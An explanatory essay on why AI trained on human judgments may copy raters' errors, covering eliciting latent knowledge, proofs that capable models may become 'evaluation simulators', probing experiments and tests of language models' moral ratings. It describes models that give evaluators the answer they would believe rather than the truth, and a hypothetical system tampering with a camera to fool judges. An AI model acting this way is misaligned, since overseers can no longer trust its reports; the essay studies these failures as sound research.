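Participants judged the repairman and the robot similarly, and the 5.6-point difference in the last column could easily be chance. Mentioning the programmers lowered approval of the robot by about 9 to 10 points. On what they should do, the engineers also received 13.4 points less approval than the robot whose programmers weren't mentioned. Some of the drops relative to the repairman were too small to rule out chance. Chen and Xie conclude that people apply stricter rules once they can see human design behind a machine.

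Chen and Xie offer two explanations for why people judge the repairman's act differently from programming a robot to do the same. Programming a robot turns a tragic exception into a standing policy, and people may object to the policy more than to the single act. Or people may object to letting a machine make such a decision at all. Either concern could reflect a real value, unlike anchoring. Both judgments may be right, and the error would be to use the verdict on the repairman to program the robot. Chen and Xie studied one artificial dilemma in one country, and they did not tell participants whether the engineers had written explicit rules or trained the robot on data, which might affect people's verdicts.

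Some participants answered differently when asked whether the train should be diverted and whether diverting it was permissible. Of the 1,002 participants, 89 said it should be diverted although doing so was impermissible, and 43 said diverting it was permissible but should not happen. Developers who collect only one kind of judgment will miss these distinctions.

### Averages and changing minds

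The examples so far involve one person's judgment, but a system trained on a crowd also has to deal with people who disagree. It could preserve a disagreement, such as the one over abortion, by reporting the percentage on each side. But a system that has to allow or block something must make a single decision, and the percentages don't determine which one is right.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to deriving ethics from average opinion. They describe a contest in which many people guessed the weight of an ox and the average came very close. This worked because the ox had a weight that anyone could check on a scale. They argue that moral questions have no such checkable answer, so there is no special reason to think the average opinion is right. They note that most people in parts of Europe hold prejudiced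 views of the Roma, and a model trained on those people's judgments could inherit the prejudice.

A crowd's judgments also reflect the time they were made in. Many people in the nineteenth century defended slavery, and in the twentieth, hostility to gay people was widespread and socially acceptable. A model that perfectly predicted people's judgments in 1850 would have repeated the defence of slavery. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's observation that one age can find absurd what an earlier age universally believed, and see no reason to expect later generations to treat today's views differently.

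Talat and colleagues think people form and change their ethics through debate and dissent, in which those who disagree can challenge accepted norms and demand reasons. They argue that a system that delivers verdicts gives people no way to take part, and they call this "populism without democracy". In their view, making the system more accurate would not solve the problem.

The objection is strongest against using a predictor to settle moral questions. It is weaker against using one to inform a debate, for instance by showing campaigners how many people hold a view and how they defend it. Talat and colleagues also rely on the distinction between common judgments and correct ones, which the predictor misses. They call discrimination against the Roma unethical whatever the majority thinks.

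### Why faithful learning copies the errors

Collecting more answers averages out random errors but not shared ones, such as a tendency to favour flattery. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draws on this difference in item 20 of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), which gives his reasons for expecting attempts to align very powerful AI to fail. He argues that human raters' errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable", so the best explanation of their answers will include those errors. A system that learns the answers faithfully will therefore correctly predict high scores for cases that mislead people into rating them highly.

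Adding raters averages out their individual errors but not a bias they share. Suppose an act deserves a 5 by the raters' own values, on a scale from 0 to 10. A shared bias adds 2 to every rating, and each rater also errs individually, typically by about 3 in either direction. With 9 raters, the individual errors typically move the average by about 3/√9 = 1. With 900, they move it by only about 0.1. The average therefore tends to get closer to 7 as raters are added.

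Training then favours the biased answer. Suppose the penalty is the square of the difference between the prediction and a rater's score. A model that predicts 7 has an average penalty of 3² = 9, which comes entirely from the individual errors. A model that predicts 5, the correct answer by the raters' values, has an average penalty of 3² + 2² = 13, so training would push it towards predicting 7.

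Yudkowsky goes further and claims that a system which perfectly learned and perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the people giving them. That outcome depends on how hard the system pursues a high score, whereas the system would copy errors in the ratings regardless. In the dialogue on biased ratings, one speaker accepts the bias but asks why it should be fatal, suggesting that a slightly wrong reward model would only lose some value where it was wrong. The other replies that an approximation is safe only if it is roughly right everywhere, and that human ratings are wildly wrong about some kinds of situation.

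The first speaker then argues that an AI given a trillion varied examples of happy situations might form a concept of happiness that is right about everything that matters. The concept might leave open whether the happy people were biological or simulated, which the speaker would not mind. The speaker would be horrified if it left open whether anyone was conscious at all, but thinks enough examples might rule that out. The second speaker agrees that an AI would probably form a human-like concept of happiness, but doubts that training on ratings would make the AI pursue it. Neither speaker offers an experiment, and they disagree partly about what training selects for.

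### Telling a mistake from a value

Developers could avoid copying errors if they knew which answers were errors. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments on learning from human comparisons, explains why this is difficult in "The easy goal inference problem is still hard". He imagines unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, so that nothing remains to predict. He still considers it a wide open problem to work out from this table, even approximately, what the person wants.

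Christiano points out that a perfectly accurate model of a person can only imitate that person. To do better, an AI also needs a model of the person's mistakes, so that it can separate the behaviour to keep from the behaviour to discard. Training for accuracy, the usual way to improve a model, does not produce a model of mistakes because it rewards reproducing good and bad decisions alike. Existing error models mostly assume that people choose well with some random noise. That can be good enough for driving, where the goal is clear and people are fairly competent, but Christiano doubts that it can work for designing a city or setting good policies.

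Armstrong and Mindermann give this difficulty a mathematical form. They split a person into a reward function R, which gives the value the person attaches to each possible action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into actions. The person's policy π is the full list of what they do in every situation, so that

p(R) = π

An observer sees only a person's judgments, not the values and reasoning behind them. A manager might give lower scores to job applicants with foreign surnames because he cares only about competence but an unnoticed prejudice distorts his scores. Or he might want colleagues who resemble him and score accordingly. These explanations assume different values and different ways of turning values into scores, yet they can predict identical scores for every applicant. Even if an AI predicts the manager's scores perfectly, those scores are not enough to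 determine whether the prejudice is one of his mistakes or one of his values.

Stranger explanations fit equally well. He might value nothing and score applicants out of fixed habit. He might even hate everything he achieves. To see this, define −p as the planner that does with any set of values what p would do with the opposite values. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

so a man with the opposite values and an exactly backwards planner would behave identically.

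When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The fixed-habit explanation needs only the policy and a short instruction to follow it. Every other explanation must also contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter. The reversed explanation is about as short as the original, because it adds only two minus signs. The explanation that most people would find sensible probably needs more information, such as exactly how strong the manager's prejudice is for each type of job. So preferring the simplest explanation won't lead to the sensible one.

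The result is limited because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and a sufficiently odd language could make any explanation the shortest. The claim that sensible explanations are longer is also a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. Still, people constantly work out each other's values and often agree about them, so they must share some assumptions about what counts as a reasonable value or a typical mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that designers have to build them into systems that infer values.

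Reward models that use the Bradley–Terry formula assume that anything systematic in people's choices reflects their values. A designer could instead assume that people's regrets reveal their mistakes. If a prejudiced manager saw the scores he had given side by side and was ashamed of them, the system would treat the prejudice as an error. But he might express shame only to look good, and the designer would need a further assumption to decide whether to believe him.

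### What the gap means if values are unsettled

Ethics still relies on judgments despite these errors. Even philosophers who distrust common opinion test their theories against cases. John Rawls, whom Delphi's developers took as a precedent, did this through his method of reflective equilibrium. It starts from *considered judgments*, which exclude those people make when they are upset, hesitant or likely to gain from the answer. This removes some of the errors before the reasoning begins.

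Suppose a landlord thinks it acceptable to refuse a Roma family because of their origin, but also thinks a landlord abroad was wrong to refuse his brother for being a foreigner. When he looks for a principle to explain both judgments, he finds that the obvious one, that landlords should not refuse tenants because of their origin, contradicts the first. He can give up that judgment, qualify the principle or look for a relevant difference between the cases. He then checks the result against his other judgments and keeps revising until they are consistent. A system that accurately predicts his judgments already has much of the information this process needs, so predicted judgments may be a reasonable place to start, but problems arise when developers treat them as final.

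Reflective equilibrium has weaknesses as a definition of what people value. Armstrong and Mindermann describe it as underdefined and disputed. The landlord's conclusion may depend on which facts he learns and who argues with him. In item 21 of his list, Yudkowsky argues that false beliefs get corrected when predictions based on them fail, but that values have no such correction, and several different sets of values could each survive reflection. Christiano suspects that cognitive science may eventually show that the question of what a person really wants "wasn't well defined". Human decisions come from many interacting processes, and the best candidate for what evolution shaped them to achieve is reproduction, which few people would accept as their ultimate value.

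The meaning of the gap depends on which of these views is right. If the landlord has definite values, such as fairness, the gap is an ordinary error. His verdict on the Roma family is wrong by his own standards to a definite degree, even if nobody can measure it.

Others identify his values with what he would judge after learning the facts and thinking carefully. On this view, the gap is the difference between his judgment today and that later one. If every reasonable way of reflecting would lead him to rent to the family, the gap is as clear as on the first view. If only some would, the size of the gap depends on which way of reflecting is used, and a designer who picks one is also making a moral choice.

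If Christiano's doubt is instead correct and the landlord has no values beyond his many judgments, there is no hidden standard for a predictor to miss. But his verdicts on the Roma family and on his brother still conflict, and he might reject the first as soon as he noticed the conflict. The gap would then be between his own judgments, such as one he gives in haste and one he would stand by. Developers could measure some of this gap by asking people the same question in different ways or asking them again after discussion.

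Talat and colleagues would say that a society should debate what the landlord ought to do, and that the Roma family must be able to take part. The gap is between a fixed set of recorded answers and that ongoing debate. Even if a predictor reported the landlord's most carefully considered view without error, the family would still have no way to challenge it.

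## Why correct training answers do not settle what the model learned

Even if developers avoided all of these errors and trained a model only on cases that people had judged rightly by their own values, they could not be sure what the model had learned. Different ways of answering can agree on every training case and disagree on later ones.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes two such ways of answering. An *honest reporter* gives its own best estimate of the truth. An *evaluation simulator* gives the answer its evaluator would believe, whether or not it is true. The paper calls these the direct translator and the human simulator, but "evaluator" also covers a committee or another AI system.

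### A model that grades care homes

Suppose a regulator wants a model to judge whether care homes treat their residents acceptably. The model reads each home's paperwork, such as its staff rota and bathing log, along with its water meter readings. An inspector reads only the paperwork and marks the home "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and the developers train the model to match these marks. They use 1,000 homes that investigators have visited, so they know the marks are right. Of these, 700 treat their residents well, and their paperwork reflects it. The other 300 neglect their residents, and their paperwork accurately records the missed baths.

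An honest reporter would use the paperwork and the meter to estimate how each home treats its residents. An evaluation simulator would predict what the inspector would conclude from the paperwork. Both would match all 1,000 marks and receive the same penalty. Testing them on more homes of the same kind would not distinguish them.

Then a manager forges a bathing log. It shows three baths a week for each of 40 residents, but the home has used barely enough water for cooking and laundry. The honest reporter answers "unacceptable", while the simulator answers "acceptable" because the inspector would. If the regulator checked both answers against the inspector's mark, the simulator would seem accurate and the honest reporter wrong.

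The simulator may give a wrong answer even when the model has the information needed for a correct one. Christiano and colleagues use the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. Part of the system predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions that lead to the best-looking one. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The system can predict the video correctly after such tampering only if its calculations reflect the tampering in some way. The problem of getting a model to report such information is known as eliciting latent knowledge.

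The obvious approach is to train the model on questions that people can answer confidently, and hope that it will also answer harder questions honestly. Christiano and colleagues find this hope plausible, since the system has already worked out what is happening and might simply report it. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method that could conceivably fail. They do not claim that training would usually produce a simulator.

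Better evidence would help. An inspector who also saw the meter readings would catch this manager, though another manager might leave the taps running to make the readings look normal. Christiano and colleagues likewise favour many independent sensors around the diamond, but they do not want to depend on the sensors, because a sufficiently sophisticated system might find a plan that fools them all.

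### The problem as a diagram

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the decision-maker can see that variable. The table describes such a diagram for the care homes.

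| Variable | What it stands for | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| T | How the home treats its residents | none |
| P | The paperwork | T |
| W | The water meter readings | T |
| E | The inspector's mark | P |
| D | The model's answer | P and W |
| U | The reward in training | D and E |

A variable is *observable* to a decision-maker if it has an arrow into their decision, and *latent* otherwise. The water readings are observable to the model but latent to the inspector. The treatment of the residents is latent to both, so each has to infer it. Friedl and colleagues note that a model may be able to infer more than its evaluator from the same data. For example, a drone might send its operator the raw measurements from a laser scanner. The drone's software can use them to estimate the shapes of nearby objects, but the operator may be unable to make sense of them.

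The diagram has no arrow from T to U. Developers can base the reward only on what they observe, so they can reward agreement with the inspector but can't directly reward being right about the residents. In the 1,000 training homes this makes no difference, because the inspector is always right. The forged log changes how the paperwork depends on the treatment, which is an example of a *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a model is trained on and those it is later given.

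### Truthful and honest answers

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it reports what the model believes. They represent a model's beliefs as a second diagram, which has its own probabilities and may differ from the real one. They take no position on whether an AI system has a mind. An answer d is honest if

Pr_A(T = d | P, W) ≥ Pr_A(T = t | P, W) for every possible value t

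where Pr_A is the probability according to the model's own diagram, given the paperwork and readings it has received. If that probability is 80 per cent for neglect, then "unacceptable" is the honest answer. Should the home turn out to be excellent and its meter broken, the answer was honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who wrongly thinks that his linesmen have taken bribes. When they correctly report that a goal was onside, he rules it offside. He is honest, since he believes the bribery story, but he is wrong.

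Developers usually have no reliable access to a model's beliefs, so they can't reward honesty directly. Rewarding correct answers would achieve much the same thing if the check on those answers were infallible, because a model could then do no better than to give its best estimate. Friedl and colleagues also prove that when a model is capable enough, and has enough information to identify the truth, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Their two main results, however, concern evaluators who can be wrong.

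### When the evaluator's mistakes are predictable

Suppose that the reward goes to answers that match the inspector's best guess:

U = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise

An inspector's mistake is *learnable* if the model's information points to one answer about the home but suggests the inspector will give another. The forged log is an example because the readings suggest neglect, but the paperwork suggests the inspector will approve. Occasional random slips are not learnable, and the honest answer still scores highest on average.

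Friedl and colleagues prove that if the inspector makes learnable mistakes during training, every *robustly capable* agent is an evaluation simulator. A robustly capable agent is one whose answers earn the highest possible expected reward under every shift in circumstances. For the home with the forged log, such an agent must answer "acceptable", because that matches the inspector's mark and earns the reward. But earlier work by Richens and Everitt shows that an agent this capable must have a nearly accurate model of its environment, so its own best estimate is "unacceptable" and its answer is dishonest.

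The same pressure appears in ordinary training on labels, even when few labels are wrong. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 training homes forged their logs and fooled the inspector, and that the honest reporter and the simulator both give their chosen answers a probability of 0.99. The penalty is about 0.01 for an answer that matches the inspector's mark and about 4.6 for one that does not. The simulator matches every mark, so its average penalty is about 0.01. The honest reporter differs from the inspector on those 10 homes, which raises its average to about 0.056. Training would therefore favour the simulator.

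This theorem covers single decisions where the best answer depends on the circumstances but does not change them. A real regulator's grades would probably affect how managers ran their homes and kept their records, and the theorem does not account for that effect.

### When the evaluator makes no mistakes in training

The other result applies to the original 1,000 homes, where the inspector was always right. Friedl and colleagues compare a rule that rewards the best estimate of how the home treats its residents with one that rewards matching the inspector's mark. The best estimate and the mark coincide for every training home, so both rules reward the same answers, and the training environment is *ambiguous* between them.

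The proof then uses a hypothetical agent that always matches the inspector's mark and has a correct picture of the environment. On the training homes, its answers are also the best possible under the rule that rewards the truth. A training method that could produce any agent with the best possible answers on those homes could therefore produce this one. But whenever the inspector is fooled, the agent answers wrongly. Perfect training feedback therefore does not guarantee an honest agent if the evaluator would make a mistake in some situation outside the training data.

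The argument rests on a more general claim that is not specific to honesty. Whenever two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere, a model may end up pursuing the wrong one. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Friedl and colleagues illustrate it with a model that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model could learn either to spot errors or to predict which errors the engineer would spot. These would produce different answers on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to notice.

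The conclusion is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. The proof shows that training may produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. According to the abstract, no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can be certain to produce an honest agent. But the theorem applies only to methods that are *indifferent* between robustly capable agents, which means that, for all the developers know, the method could produce any of them.

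### How far the assumptions hold

The proof relies mainly on the assumption of indifference, which is that training might return any agent that does well on the training data. It follows almost immediately that training might return a bad one. Real training is probably not strictly indifferent, since it starts from a particular model and changes it in small steps, which makes some solutions easier to reach than others. But developers may not know which solutions it favours, and the definition counts a method as indifferent if they can't rule out either outcome.

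Christiano and colleagues give reasons why training might favor an honest reporter and reasons why it might favor a simulator. The honest reporter may have an advantage because the model's calculations already contain the information it needs. But it has to translate those calculations into human concepts, and the translation may take more computation as the model grows. A simulator only has to imitate a person's reasoning about what the person can see, however large the model is. Several training methods aim to make honest reporting more likely. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for example, trains a model to answer for evaluators of varying quality, in the hope that it can later answer for an ideal one.

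Another assumption, which may be false, is that the model and the developers divide the world into the same variables. In the diamond example, a model might represent what is at each point in space, while a person thinks in terms of "inside the vault" or "out of the country". Christiano and colleagues suggest a simple translation, which finds the diamond's position and checks which description fits. Nobody has a comparable rule for "neglect" or "dignity". Two inspectors with the same complete record of a resident's day might disagree about whether it shows neglect, so choosing the right translation would involve a moral judgment.

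The proofs also need each question to have a true answer. "Did the residents have baths?" has one, but philosophers dispute whether "Does the home treat its residents acceptably?" has one too. Christiano and colleagues avoid this difficulty by asking only about plain facts that are "not philosophically fraught", such as whether the diamond is still there.

This restricts the theorems less than it might seem, because many moral judgments depend on plain facts. The inspector and the honest reporter might agree that leaving residents unwashed is wrong and disagree only about whether it happened. The theorems apply directly to that disagreement. For the moral part, an honest reporter could give the verdict the inspector would reach if she had all the model's information. It is unclear, though, what an honest answer would be where informed people still disagree.

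The simulator does not have this difficulty, because what an inspector will write on a form is a fact even if there are no moral facts. A sceptic about moral truth therefore can't conclude that training would produce an honest reporter instead. If the developers only want to forecast judgments, as Delphi's developers said they did, a simulator is what they want. The distinction matters when people treat a forecast of the inspector's judgments as a report on how residents live.

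### Whether values are a natural thing to learn

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that training might lead to human values without any special effort. Like Christiano, he thinks that predicting people perfectly would not be enough to reveal what they value. Even a simulation of every molecule in a group of people would not show an engineer which part of it represents their values. He thinks the important thing is whether the model also contains a simple representation of those values.

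Wentworth thinks AI systems may learn a simple representation of human values, because neural networks do this with other complicated things. Trees are enormously complicated collections of molecules, yet many different networks learn to represent "tree" simply, for instance with a single artificial neuron. He explains this with what he calls natural abstractions. The exact position of each molecule in a tree makes no difference to anything far away, but the tree's general features do. A system with limited computing power therefore saves computation by keeping a summary, and different systems tend to arrive at similar summaries. He estimated a chance of about 70 per cent that a broad class of systems trained to predict would learn a simple representation of human values.

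Wentworth is far less confident about the next step, in which developers would train such a system further on data about what people want and hope that it used its existing representation of values instead of learning how the data came about. The data would have to be good enough to point towards human values but too noisy for the system to work out in detail how people produced it, and he warns that no data may meet both conditions. He gave this step a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success if the simple representation was there, and the whole path about a 10 per cent chance in the short term. He later said that he had stated part of the argument poorly. He was claiming that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and was agnostic about whether values themselves are.

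If Wentworth is right, training favors some solutions over others, and a model might become an honest reporter because it already has the concepts it needs. These estimates are one person's judgment, however, and his account agrees with Friedl and colleagues about what could go wrong. If the inspector's mistakes follow a pattern, a capable enough model gains by learning that pattern. A model too weak to tell which forged logs will fool the inspector might do best by relying on its concept of neglect, while a stronger one could learn the difference. Improving the model can therefore remove the conditions that Wentworth's hope depends on.

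### Reading the answer from inside the model

The theorems concern training that uses only a model's behaviour. Researchers can also look at its *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether the truth can be recovered from these numbers when the model's answer is wrong.

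Researchers fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 models. The training answers were correct if the prompt contained the name Alice, but followed a systematic error if it contained the name Bob. For example, Bob accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high, and he took a region's capital to be its most populous city. The resulting models gave different answers depending on the name, and their answers for Bob resemble those of a simulator that has learned an evaluator's mistakes.

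The researchers then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that estimate from the model's activations whether a statement is true. They trained the probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's questions, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could have learned to track either one. The same ambiguity makes it hard to tell the honest reporter from the simulator. Probes that read the middle stages of the calculation mostly kept tracking the correct answer, while those that read later stages sometimes matched Bob's errors.

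Mallen and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so that guessing gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1. They then calculated how much of the distance between an untruthful and a truthful baseline a probe recovered:

share recovered = (probe − untruthful baseline) / (truthful baseline − untruthful baseline)

The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap between the untruthful and truthful baselines. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method scored 0.79, about 75 per cent of the way from the untruthful baseline of 0.53 to the truthful one of 0.87. A separate detector, fitted only to Alice's easy questions, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. It could flag a suspect answer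 without supplying the right one.

The results varied with the material. On a set of science questions, the best method recovered only 40 per cent. On two other sets, the models had barely learned Bob's errors, so the percentages there mean little. When the researchers varied the prompt wording for one model, the average across all methods fell from 63 to 41 per cent, though the strongest methods declined much less.

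This is encouraging evidence that a model can represent the truth while giving a different answer, and that people can sometimes recover that truth. But the researchers had planted the errors, had also trained the models to answer correctly for Alice, and knew the right answer to every question. Bob's errors also followed simple rules, whereas an inspector's judgment of a bathing log would be much harder to imitate. A regulator could train a probe on the homes that investigators had visited and apply it to the others, but could not be sure whether it detected neglect or what looks like neglect to an inspector. For a moral question on which people disagree even when they know the facts, there would be no agreed answers for training or checking the probe.

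### Knowing values and being guided by them

By 2023, language models could answer everyday moral questions well enough that Matthew Barnett started an argument about older worries with *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), which discusses researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky had written an essay arguing that people's wishes leave out most of what they care about. In it, a genie grants a wish to get one's mother out of a burning building by throwing her out of it. Barnett observed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, usually did what people meant, not just what they literally said.

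Barnett distinguished between an AI system understanding human values, giving people a usable way to tell good outcomes from bad ones, and caring about good outcomes. He agreed that the institute's researchers had never thought a highly intelligent system would fail to understand values, but he argued that they had expected it to be hard to build something that could score outcomes as reliably as an ordinary person. GPT-4 seemed close to that, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good. He concluded that the researchers should consider alignment somewhat easier than they had thought, though he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

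Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard to get a superintelligent system to predict "what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down". He considers it straightforward in theory to give a system accurate beliefs, but hard to shape its preferences. He thinks the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the system's preferences.

In the discussion beneath the post, one objector compared GPT-4 to a stranger on the telephone. The objector argued that a designer could write a program that phones a random number and asks what is good, but nobody would call that progress on alignment. Others replied that a language model, unlike the stranger, can be part of the system itself and share all the information behind a decision.

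Barnett's observation weakens the older view that engineers would have to write out human values by hand, but it doesn't show whether a model will act on those values. The proof about perfect training feedback explains why, since the agent in it goes wrong despite having a fully accurate picture of its environment. An evaluation simulator could likewise represent the neglect in the care home correctly and still answer "acceptable", so testing how well a model understands care homes would not rule out this failure.

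But the same reasoning does not show that GPT-4 lacked the right preferences. One commenter asked what evidence there was that it merely predicted human preferences without having them. Good behaviour on familiar cases is consistent with both descriptions. Another commenter, Vojta Kovarik, thought that current models do care about people's preferences, but saw it as an open question whether a much more powerful model would do so robustly.

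*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts that a system can know what "honesty" means without being motivated by it. But it argues that today's models learn such concepts very early, which makes the concepts more likely to shape their motivations. Natural selection, by contrast, could not point human motives directly at reproductive success. This is a reason for some optimism, but the argument applies to unwelcome concepts too. A model that has read thousands of inspection reports probably has a concept of what satisfies an inspector as well as a concept of neglect. Learning both early does not determine which one training will connect to the model's answers.

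## What tests show about the moral judgments of language models

Developers cannot tell from a model's training which concept guides its answers, but researchers can compare those answers with people's. They have done so many times since 2023, mostly with general-purpose language models. The result depends on which kind of agreement they measure. A model agrees with people *on average* if its ratings of many acts rise and fall with theirs. It agrees *in structure* if its judgments also depend on the same features of a situation and fit together in the same way. For example, two neighbours may both condemn a burglary, one because the victim was poor and the other because burglary is illegal. They will agree about every burglary of a poor household but disagree when the victim is a millionaire. People ask language models about cases that no test contained, and high average agreement is little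 help in those cases if the model responds to the wrong features.

### High correlations, different ratings

Dillion and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to rate 464 scenarios from earlier psychological studies, which ranged from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) recount in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that this result encouraged the idea that models could replace human participants in some experiments.

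A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. If x_i is people's average rating of act i, y_i is the model's rating, and x̄ and ȳ are the means over all acts, then

r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² × Σ(y_i − ȳ)²)

Correlation does not measure differences in level or scale. If people rate four acts −2, −1, 1 and 2 and a model rates them −4, −2, 2 and 4, the correlation is 1, even though each of the model's ratings is double the human one.

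A model can also reach a high correlation without distinguishing degrees of good and bad if every act is plainly one or the other. Suppose that people's average ratings scatter by about half a point around −3 for the bad half of the acts and around +3 for the good half. A model that rated every bad act −3 and every good act +3 would reach a correlation of about 0.99.

According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), Matthew Grizzard and his team compared the ratings of two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people for 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The correlations were high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. One model used only nine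 different scores and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Averages over many people take more values than single ratings do, which may explain part of this. Someone who only wants a rough ranking could accept the exaggeration, and rescaling could correct some of it, but rescaling cannot separate two situations to which the model gave the same score.

### Similar words, different meaning

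Schröder and colleagues suspected that models did well on the 464 scenarios because similar sentences were common in their training text. If so, a small edit that changed a scenario's meaning should move people's ratings more than the models'. To test this, they made such edits to 30 of the scenarios.

The researchers randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the reworded items, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets ten times: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama-3.1 70b, and Centaur, a version of Llama further trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychological experiments. The table gives average ratings for three pairs of original and reworded items.

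| Original and reworded act | People, original | People, reworded | GPT-4o-mini, original | GPT-4o-mini, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 | 0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | −1.35 | 3.86 | 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 | 1.24 | −3.96 | −1.59 |

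On the original items, every model's ratings had a correlation of at least 0.97 with people's. Rewording the items changed people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points, up or down. It changed GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75, Llama's by 1.18 and Centaur's by 1.25. Centaur is a version of Llama trained further to predict people, but that training made it barely more responsive to the rewording.

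The original items resemble the easy case described above. Every one had an average human rating below −1.9 or above 2.3, so a model could score well by doing little more than telling good from bad. Many of the reworded items had averages near zero, which makes a high correlation harder to reach and may explain some of the fall in the correlations to between 0.46 and 0.64. The difference in how far ratings moved does not depend on this effect.

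Some of the reworded items are very odd. In one, a person closes a lift door before an elderly mosquito can get in, and in another, a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten. The instructions told both people and models that strange wording was not an error, but a model might still treat such a sentence as a garbled version of the familiar one. That habit would be useful with users who mistype. This explanation does not apply to the item about rightfully convicted prisoners, because its wording is clear.

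All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, ran the opposite test on five more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Madur described each of ten scenarios in two ways with the same meaning. Every model gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine scenarios, whether or not it reasoned at length before answering. This is reassuring about irrelevant changes of wording, but a model that ignored edits altogether would also pass this test and would fail the one with the prisoners, so the two results are compatible. The study used only ten pairs and had no human participants.

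### The same verdict with different motives

Judgments of a person's character and motives also have to fit together. Someone who thinks a colleague acted out of spite will usually think less of the colleague's character, but two people can agree about the character while disagreeing about the motive. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) tested both kinds of judgment with a story about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two earlier samples of 125 and 742 people had rated the physician's character and motives on six-point scales, and Wu and Dreher gave five models the same task.

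The models' average character ratings for the four versions correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with those of the smaller sample. Like people, most models gave a higher rating to a physician who reported the fraud than to one who did not. The table shows how much each rating changed between silence and reporting.

| Rater | Wish to help others | Hostility | Sense of duty | Self-interest | Good character |
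|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.01 | +0.66 | +2.55 | −0.80 | +1.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.74 | −0.20 | +1.74 | −1.06 | +1.12 |
| GPT-4o | +2.60 | −0.15 | +3.62 | −0.73 | +2.27 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | +2.15 | +0.49 | +4.95 | −2.76 | +2.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.65 | +0.26 | +0.62 | −0.31 | +0.62 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +3.52 | −0.38 | +3.93 | −3.07 | +2.61 |

People thought the whistleblower was dutiful, somewhat more hostile than the silent physician, and no kinder. Every model attributed a much stronger wish to help others to the whistleblower, and most saw little or no extra hostility. Wu and Dreher point out that rescaling would not remove this difference, because people and models disagree about which motives go with the act. People who saw more hostility in the physician also rated the physician's character lower, but this link was clearly weaker in four of the five models.

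A correlation over four averages is weak evidence of agreement. Llama's correlation was 0.92 even though it gave almost identical character ratings to the silent physician and the one who went to the press. The weaker connection between hostility and character is also uncertain, because the models often gave the highest possible rating, and ratings that hardly vary can't show a strong connection. The test also used only one story. Still, a manager who used such a model to predict how staff would treat a whistleblower would probably expect a warmer reception than the whistleblower got.

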